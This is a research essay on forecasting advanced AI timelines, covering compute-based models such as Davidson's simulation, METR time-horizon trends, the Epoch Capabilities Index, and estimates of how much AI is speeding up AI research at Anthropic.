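Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy replaced Cotra's trend lines with a simulation in which AI progress affects investment and research. In each time step, the simulation multiplies software efficiency, operations per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run, then uses this to calculate the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate. Davidson's best guess is that AI could perform 20% of these tasks, weighted by economic value, after a training run equivalent to 10<sup>32</sup> operations with 2020 algorithms, and all of them after one equivalent to 10<sup>36</sup>. Automation adds to research on software and chips, and raises GDP, which increases the money available for training. The next time step starts from these improved inputs.

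Davidson assumes that companies and governments "wake up" to AI's potential once it can automate about 6% of tasks, and that investment then speeds up. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a limit. World spending on computing doubles about every three years, and research budgets also grow faster.

Comparing versions of the simulation separates the effect of investment from that of automation. Going from 20% to 100% of tasks takes about 12 years with investment alone and about five with automation included. Davidson estimated that, relative to Cotra's model, automation brought the final milestone forward by about six years and faster growth in training budgets by about two. Other features of the simulation delay it. Using Cotra's distribution of training requirements, Davidson got a median of 2043, compared with the 2053 he gives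 for Cotra's model, although his milestone of automating all cognitive tasks was more demanding.

Davidson set the growth rates of investment before and after the "wake-up" by judgement, drawing on precedents such as wartime expansion of munitions production, rather than deriving them from companies' incentives. He calls these assumptions "hacky". The simulation's dates therefore depend on investors behaving as he assumes. The simulation also ignores delays in deploying AI and shortages of data.

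Later data showed a larger problem with the algorithmic rate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the assumptions in both models with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware, but they assumed algorithms would improve about 1.3-fold a year, when the measured rate was threefold. As a result, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but the measured growth was 10.7-fold. (The 3.6 is higher than Cotra's long-run 2.5, probably because she expected spending to grow faster before 2025.) Under the formula, growth at the measured rate instead of the expected one cuts the wait for any given gain almost in half.

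Cotra wrote that she had researched algorithmic progress less than any other part of the model. She relied mainly on one study of image classifiers and assumed slower progress than it had found. When John Crox reran Davidson's simulation in 2025 with newer figures, the projected date of full automation moved from about 2040 to about 2030. Faster growth in compute and algorithms alone moved it to late 2034, and a lower training requirement accounted for the rest.

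An error in an assumed growth rate shows up within a few years, long before the milestone arrives. Forecasters can compare each rate with new measurements every year and recalculate the date.

### The required gain is barely known

No comparable check exists for the required gain. Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, and Davidson thought the gap between automating 20% and 100% of tasks could be anywhere from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold. Both used evidence from biology because they had little other evidence.

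The effect of this uncertainty on the date depends on how fast effective compute grows. At the rate in Cotra's model, 2.5-fold a year, each extra factor of ten adds about two and a half years. At recent measured rates of spending, hardware and algorithmic improvement, it adds ten months. Crossing all 13 orders of magnitude would take 11 years at the recent rates, compared with 33 at the rate in Cotra's model.

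But spending cannot grow at today's rate for 11 years. Growth of 3.5-fold a year would raise the cost of a $100 million training run to about $85 trillion, which is most of the world's annual output. A high compute requirement therefore delays the milestone both because developers need more compute and because they have to acquire much of it after spending growth has slowed. If the requirement is low, they may reach it before growth slows.

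The date depends somewhat less on the requirement in Davidson's simulation than in Cotra's method, because partly capable AI helps with the remaining work. Raising the requirement a million-fold, from 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>39</sup> operations, delays the date by 12 years in Davidson's best-guess runs (from 2038 to 2050) and by 19 years in Cotra's method (from 2043 to 2062).

### Better algorithms need more compute

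Recent experiments suggest that algorithmic progress depends on how much companies spend, though the formula treats the two as independent. Earlier researchers had estimated that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the improvements behind that gain. They removed well-known innovations from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the innovations they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. Others described in the literature gave a further gain of less than tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

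They found much of the missing gain by changing the scale of training. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a better one. They extrapolate that the advantage grows to about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which matter more in larger runs, account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

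If this is right, part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from larger budgets, and that part would shrink if compute stopped growing. The evidence for the effect is good at small scale, but the team's largest models had fewer than 30 million adjustable parameters, so the figures for frontier models depend on a long extrapolation. The historical record may also overstate how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. Researchers looked for methods that suited large budgets because budgets were growing, and they might have found other improvements if budgets had stayed small. Standard estimates cannot settle the question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, assumes in its main estimate that new methods add the same capability at every scale, and leaves testing that assumption to future work.

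Compute also affects algorithms through experiments, since researchers have to train models to learn which ideas work. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model around this link. They assume that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress and that new ideas may become harder to find. After an adjustment period, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency then settles at a fixed multiple, r, of the growth rate of compute. In the notation used above, A = (S × H)<sup>r</sup>, and the formula becomes:

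T = ln G ÷ [(1 + r) × ln(S × H)]

The table below applies both versions to the 1,000-fold example. It sets r at 1.07, which keeps algorithmic progress at threefold a year when spending doubles. Whitfill and colleagues cite a similar value, 0.95, for OpenAI.

| Spending on the largest run | Years if algorithms improve independently | Years if their growth depends on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 4.8 | 9.9 |
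| Doubles every year | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Triples every year | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Under these assumptions, flat spending delays the milestone by almost seven years relative to yearly doubling, instead of 1.6 years. Extra spending also becomes more valuable, though the returns still diminish. The 9.9-year figure is probably too high, because the calculation slows algorithmic progress from the first day, when it would actually slow gradually after spending levelled off.

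### How long a compute slowdown would delay milestones

Whitfill and colleagues use their model to forecast METR's time horizon. They find that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. They then apply this to OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2029 on the old trend and in 2033 with the slowdown. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate. A slowdown that begins in 2028 would hardly delay a milestone due that year.

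As a test, the team compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods stay almost the same. A single relationship between compute and time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within these families, and about 95% after the team adjusted for how efficiently developers had split compute between model size and data. Returns seemed to level off slightly for the largest models. When the team allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. Because the test covered only two model families, the evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

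Leaving human researchers out of the model, by assuming that research depends only on compute, matters less than one might expect. With OpenAI's researchers included and their number still growing, halving compute growth still slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45%. The assumption matters far more if AI can do the research, because it rules out a feedback loop in which better software alone produces still better software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study of time horizons, predicts a milder effect from slower compute growth, because extra investment in algorithms would partly make up for scarcer compute.

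How far research labour can replace compute is unsettled. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this from data on AI companies and gets opposite answers from two reasonable specifications. In the baseline specification, labour substitutes easily for compute. In the other, which accounts for the rising cost of experiments at frontier scale, the two are strong complements, so adding researchers, human or artificial, achieves little without more chips. The data on research compute and wages are too limited to decide between the specifications.

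In METR's simpler timelines model, both labour and compute contribute to AI research. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more and more slowly, while AI takes over a rising share of research tasks. The median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is still 2032. Changing the relative importance of labour and compute moves that date only modestly, because automation increases the supply of labour while compute keeps growing. The date depends more on how quickly capability gains turn into automated work and how quickly further software improvements become harder to find. Forecasters who expect AI to contribute little to research should therefore allow for delays closer to those estimated by Whitfill and colleagues.

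## Extending the trend in what AI systems can do

Since nobody knows how much compute a milestone requires, many forecasters extend a trend in capability instead. They need a measure that keeps rising as systems improve and some idea of what level corresponds to the milestone. METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure. Even Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

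### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and making a financial testing tool run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Software scores every task.

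METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would be. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.

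An AI agent, meaning a model combined with software that lets it use tools, then attempts each task several times. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>β</sup>]

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success), and β describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the chance of success is 80%, is h ÷ 4<sup>1/β</sup>. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, the 80% horizon is 24 minutes, and the chance of success on an eight-hour task is 23%.

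That fivefold gap is typical of the original results, in which 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler pattern in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, so the measured success rates do not quite fit this pattern.

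A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

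### Results since 2025

The original study found that the 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and removed or corrected some flawed ones. The change made recent progress look faster:

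| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly tests the new suite, because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. In the other rows, the doubling time fell by about a fifth, mainly because the new tasks lowered the scores of older models such as GPT-4 and raised those of newer ones such as GPT-5.

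Other estimates of the recent doubling time are a little longer than METR's 89 days. *METR Time Horizons* estimates about three and a half months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median was four months and Lifland's was four and a half. Both had previously assumed five and a half.

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Blockchain News' *Claude Mythos hits 3 hour METR horizon* reports that the model's 80% horizon was three hours and six minutes, which is within the measurable range. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an 80% horizon of about one hour. Taken literally, those two results imply that the horizon doubles about every five weeks.

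Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered what would follow if horizons had begun to double every month, though its author thought the jump was probably an outlier. Later results support that view. METR published a new suite on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

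### From three hours to a working year

Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is a good starting point for a forecast because it lies within the range that METR could measure. Suppose a milestone requires an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The number of doublings needed from 3.1 hours is:

log<sub>2</sub>(2,000 ÷ 3.1) = 9.3

If each doubling takes four months, these doublings will take 37 months from May 2026 and finish in mid-2029. If each takes seven months, they will take 65 months and finish in late 2031. Requiring three working years adds only 1.6 doublings. The table also shows what happens if the trend speeds up or slows down.

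| Growth of the 80% horizon | One working year | Three working years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | June 2029 | December 2029 |
| Doubles every 7 months | October 2031 | September 2032 |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less than the last | June 2028 | August 2028 |
| Doubles every 4 months until January 2027, then every 7 | April 2031 | March 2032 |

The forecast depends much more on the pace of the trend than on the required horizon. Tripling the required horizon adds six months at the fast rate, while going from the fast rate to the slow one adds more than two years. If the trend speeds up, the required horizon hardly matters. When each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the formula reaches every horizon by September 2029. No real system could follow that curve to its end, but even a mild acceleration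 can shorten a forecast considerably.

The main argument for acceleration is that long tasks may all demand the same general skills. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports a common view that an AI able to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months. One reader objected that junior programmers who can build a feature in a few weeks are not necessarily ready to lead a project lasting years. The objection has some merit, since leading a large project takes judgement about what to build as well as persistence.

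Progress could also slow. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the faster growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could expand this training quickly while it used little of their compute, but that becomes harder once it takes a large share. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that the doubling time would return towards seven months in 2026 or 2027. The November figure of 3.6 months does not yet show this slowdown.

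The choice of success rate also changes the date. If GPT-6 Astra's working week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, a working year at the same success rate is 5.6 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, that gives mid-2028, compared with early 2029 for the 80% horizon at the same pace. A forecaster should choose the rate according to how much harm failures do and how easily people can spot them. A programmer who can run a test and discard bad code can make good use of a system that fails half the time, but a ship's captain can't.

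### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons mostly measure work with software, so forecasters compare them with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a broader measure that combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Benchmarks saturate quickly, so a model from 2023 may share no informative benchmark with one from 2026. But models released in between have scores on both older and newer benchmarks, and Epoch AI uses these overlaps to place all the models and benchmarks on one scale.

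Each benchmark has its own logistic curve, which gives a model's expected score at each level of the index. The fit estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability together, so a model gains more from doing well on hard tests than on easy ones. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reproduces Epoch AI's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150.

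GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. If scores kept rising from there at the pace since September 2024, about 14 points a year, they would reach about 168 in November 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter for that month reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which by this rough calculation is five or six months ahead of the trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days, so the result was not limited to one developer.

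Extending the trend for another year gives an ECI score of about 188 in November 2027. Epoch AI's curves can convert that into expected benchmark scores, but nobody knows which jobs a system scoring 188 could do. Time horizons are easier to interpret because their unit is human working time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes this as a trade-off. The ECI can combine many kinds of benchmark because it doesn't tie its scale to anything outside them.

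Both measures show progress becoming roughly twice as fast in early 2024, which makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks created the change. This evidence would be stronger if the measures were independent, but both include coding tests, which AI companies work hard to improve on. The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Anthropic's internal version showed a sharper jump for Mythos Preview than outside estimates on Epoch AI's scale did.

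Neither scale guarantees that equal steps are equally hard. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can show which model is better but not how much better, so the shape of a trend line means little. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly evenly with the logarithm of human time. Their result is a reason to distrust growth rates that depend heavily on models whose time horizons fall in that range, but it doesn't overturn the exponential trend.

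The single ECI scale also hides differences between skills. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so a system can overtake experts on the overall index while failing at something simple that a job requires. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one. This describes current systems better, but forecasters must decide how much of each ability the milestone requires.

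### Too few long tasks

The most obvious weakness of the time-horizon trend is METR's shortage of hard tasks. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks estimated at more than eight hours. As a result, its estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

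Adding tasks would help narrow that interval only if their lengths were near the horizon. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes, and those results provide almost no information about where its success rate falls to half.

METR replies that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. All models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard set shifts their scores in the same direction and leaves the growth rate largely unchanged. An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either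 direction.

Such an error has a limited effect on a forecast. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. Even the whole interval for Opus 4.6 corresponds to only about 15 months. An error that grows with task length matters more because it changes the slope. For example, if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, those tasks would seem shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. The January revision also showed that a different mix of tasks can change the doubling time by a fifth.

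Longer tasks are expensive to build and hard to time. A METR employee, replying to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, said that the incomplete set of human timings had already taken several researcher-years. METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a set of longer programming tasks, but models had partly saturated it before it was finished. *BRIDGE* (2026) instead tries to predict human times from the performance of AI models, so that each benchmark would not need a new human study. For very long tasks, however, there would be few human timings to check the predictions against. METR's November suite includes much longer tasks than the old one, but most of its human times are estimates, so the doubling time calculated from it is less reliable than earlier figures.

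Saturation is fairly easy to spot because the best models solve most of the longest tasks and the upper end of the confidence interval moves far above the central estimate. Forecasters should then use the 80% horizon, if it is still within range, or wait for harder tasks.

### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people, unstated requirements and results that can't be scored automatically. METR rated the longer tasks in its original study on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task, and found that AI did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves, and METR has since found exponential trends in other fields, though the length of task AI can complete varies widely between them. If the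 gap between clean and ordinary work stays constant, it delays a milestone by a fixed amount without changing the trend.

Part of the gap arises because METR times people who start with little knowledge of the project. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 2,000 hours would take an insider three to ten weeks. The true difference is probably smaller for tasks this long, since a newcomer would learn the project along the way. Still, a one-year horizon may represent much less than a year's work by an experienced employee.

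Company data suggest an even larger gap. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used figures published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate horizons on the work their staff give to AI. Faisal reports that Naam's 80% horizons were about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. A 41-fold gap is 5.4 doublings, which would take 21 months to close at four months per doubling and more than three years at seven.

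These figures are hard to interpret because employees may hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models perform worse on real work from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Forecasters don't know whether that gap is constant, because nobody has tracked it for long enough on comparable work.

Models did poorly on the few tasks in METR's November update that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and that the staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. According to Faisal, Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier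 had been clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a growth rate for them yet.

One reason to expect AI systems' judgement to lag behind their coding is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. METR's trend is therefore more reliable for forecasting a milestone such as Automated Coder than for forecasting when AI systems will be able to choose research directions.

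### No agreed horizon for automation

Even a perfect measurement would not show how long a horizon is needed. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon required for Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

Cotra suggests that a much shorter horizon might be enough. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to divide, and companies nearly always split a project lasting years into smaller pieces. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could plan and assign the pieces while others carried them out, and together they might handle software projects of any size. Eighty hours is 4.7 doublings above Mythos Preview's 80% horizon. At the faster rate, AI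 systems would reach it in late 2027, two years before they would reach a horizon of three working years.

Cotra doubts that dividing a long project into smaller tasks would fully work. Workers benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing a six-month project precisely enough for people who lack that understanding might take two months. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring very long tasks by the calendar time a large human team needs, instead of the hours one person would take. That might be a better guide to difficulty, since extra people cannot shorten work whose steps must happen in order.

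Forecasters can make their choice of required horizon testable by fixing it in advance, along with the success rate and the kind of task. If AI systems reach that level and companies still depend on human engineers for the same work, the requirement was too low or the tasks were cleaner than real work. If companies stop needing those engineers before then, the requirement was too high. Forecasters who revise the required horizon as models improve should report that change separately from changes in the trend.

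## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasters who use trend lines and compute formulas usually assume that research will continue at about its recent pace. If AI systems do a growing share of that research, its pace depends on how good they already are, and forecasts that ignore this will tend to give dates that are too late. To account for this effect, forecasters need two quantities that people often confuse. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the work of the people who use it. AI-driven acceleration is the factor by which AI speeds up AI progress as a whole. It is smaller than uplift because progress also comes from larger training runs, which need more chips however fast researchers work.

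### The feedback loop and its limits

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, a British government introduction to the subject from November 2026, describes a loop in which more capable AI agents can do more research, and that research produces more capable agents. At the leading companies, agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people set the priorities and judge the results. Strictly speaking, recursive self-improvement means a loop that needs no human help, but executives often use the term for any AI help in building the next model.

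Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the loop doesn't necessarily gather speed. The outcome depends on what Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call the returns to software R&D. Let n be the number of times software efficiency doubles when researchers double their cumulative effort. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes 2<sup>1/n</sup> times as much work. So:

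time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2<sup>1/n − 1</sup>

Progress speeds up by itself only if n is greater than 1. If n is 2, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, infinitely many would in theory fit into three and a half years. If n is 1, progress continues at a steady pace. If n is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress fades.

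The condition is stricter if researchers need compute to test their ideas. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that research speed is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. Doubling the AI workforce on the same chips then makes research only 46% faster, so n has to exceed 1.8. Data from AI companies support opposite conclusions about how easily labour can replace compute, so it is not yet known whether the condition holds. Eth and Davidson also consider how long each new system takes to train. GPT-4.5's training run lasted at least three months, and extra researchers would not necessarily have shortened it.

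Today's AI also has a limited effect because it does only part of the work. If researchers spend half their time coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would at most double their output. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a summary of an expert workshop, reports that participants disagreed about how far the automation of AI research could go. But AI can speed up progress considerably without meeting the condition for a runaway process, because companies also keep adding chips and staff.

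### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence from inside a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

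METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
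| Anthropic's index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

A factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, between October 2025 and October 2026. This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one could read the released models alone as showing a single jump, at Mythos Preview, with no other change of pace. Once the internal models are included, a single jump no longer explains the results. Outsiders who follow only public releases may therefore notice an acceleration late.

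METR offers two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A third possibility is that other developers accelerated less.

Faster AI progress does not show that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration, in 2024, coincided with the first reasoning models, which used a new method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the latest acceleration. METR staff guess that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but say this is substantially uncertain. They think other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

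Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. METR also acknowledged that much of that material had several plausible interpretations. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

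According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's estimates are close to METR's. In a public document in August, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The agreement is weak confirmation because both organisations worked from Anthropic's data. The evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic is fairly strong, but a factor of exactly two depends on choices of analysis and on judgements that outsiders cannot examine.

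### From twice the progress to ten times the uplift

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

Cotra measures progress by effective compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms must supply all the extra growth. If algorithms previously supplied a share s of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, they must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast to double the total growth rate. Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3 times corresponds to a share between two thirds and a half. Cotra then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

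Next, Cotra allows for the compute that researchers need for experiments and assumes that it matters as much as their labour:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

With the same compute, improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute offset this well enough to keep progress steady. Sustaining a faster pace requires labour to grow faster too. Since the human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate, the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the uplift needed after several months of faster progress is a factor of about ten, but warns that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

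An uplift of ten in this sense means each researcher does ten days' work in one. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and some steps can't start until others finish.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table gives the uplift needed before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, assuming that AI caused all of the acceleration.

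| Overall pace relative to the earlier rate | Uplift if algorithms supplied two thirds of earlier growth | Uplift if they supplied half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 2 times | 6.3 | 9 |
| 3 times | 16 | 25 |

METR's plausible range for overall progress is therefore consistent with an uplift of about two to 25. If AI caused only 80% of the extra speed, a doubled pace implies an uplift of 4.8 to 6.8 instead of 6.3 to 9. The share of growth that comes from algorithms is also uncertain. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, algorithms account for only 41% of the growth, and a doubled pace implies an uplift of 12.

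Giving labour and compute equal weight is a simplification. With Greenblatt's weights, Cotra's range of 4 to 9 becomes 3.5 to 7.4. If labour and compute are strong complements, perhaps no uplift could have doubled the pace, and something else would have to explain most of METR's result. The derivation is therefore more useful for checking a claim than for measuring uplift. For example, someone who believes that AI has doubled Anthropic's progress should also expect its researchers to be working several times faster than before.

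### Measuring uplift directly

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. This evidence is weaker because people don't judge their own speed accurately. In an early-2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks open-source developers could do with AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes this partly to inexperience with AI, which should not affect Anthropic's staff. METR has since found that newer models do speed developers up, but its randomised method has become unreliable because developers are reluctant to work without AI.

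Surveys inside AI companies have further problems. In March 2026 the median respondent to an Anthropic survey reported producing four times as much with AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls on the company to disclose the question and how long people spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

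Counting what researchers produce avoids relying on their impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, this gives:

uplift = 8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.8

The answer stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work.

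The amount of code written is a doubtful measure of output, though, because developers in METR's trial added perhaps 1.8 times as many lines to a task when they could use AI. Correcting for that lowers Kwa's estimate to about two. People also use AI to write things they would not have written by hand, such as a viewer for the dependencies between a project's tasks, and some may code more because it has become more fun. Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate for the uplift from coding agents alone.

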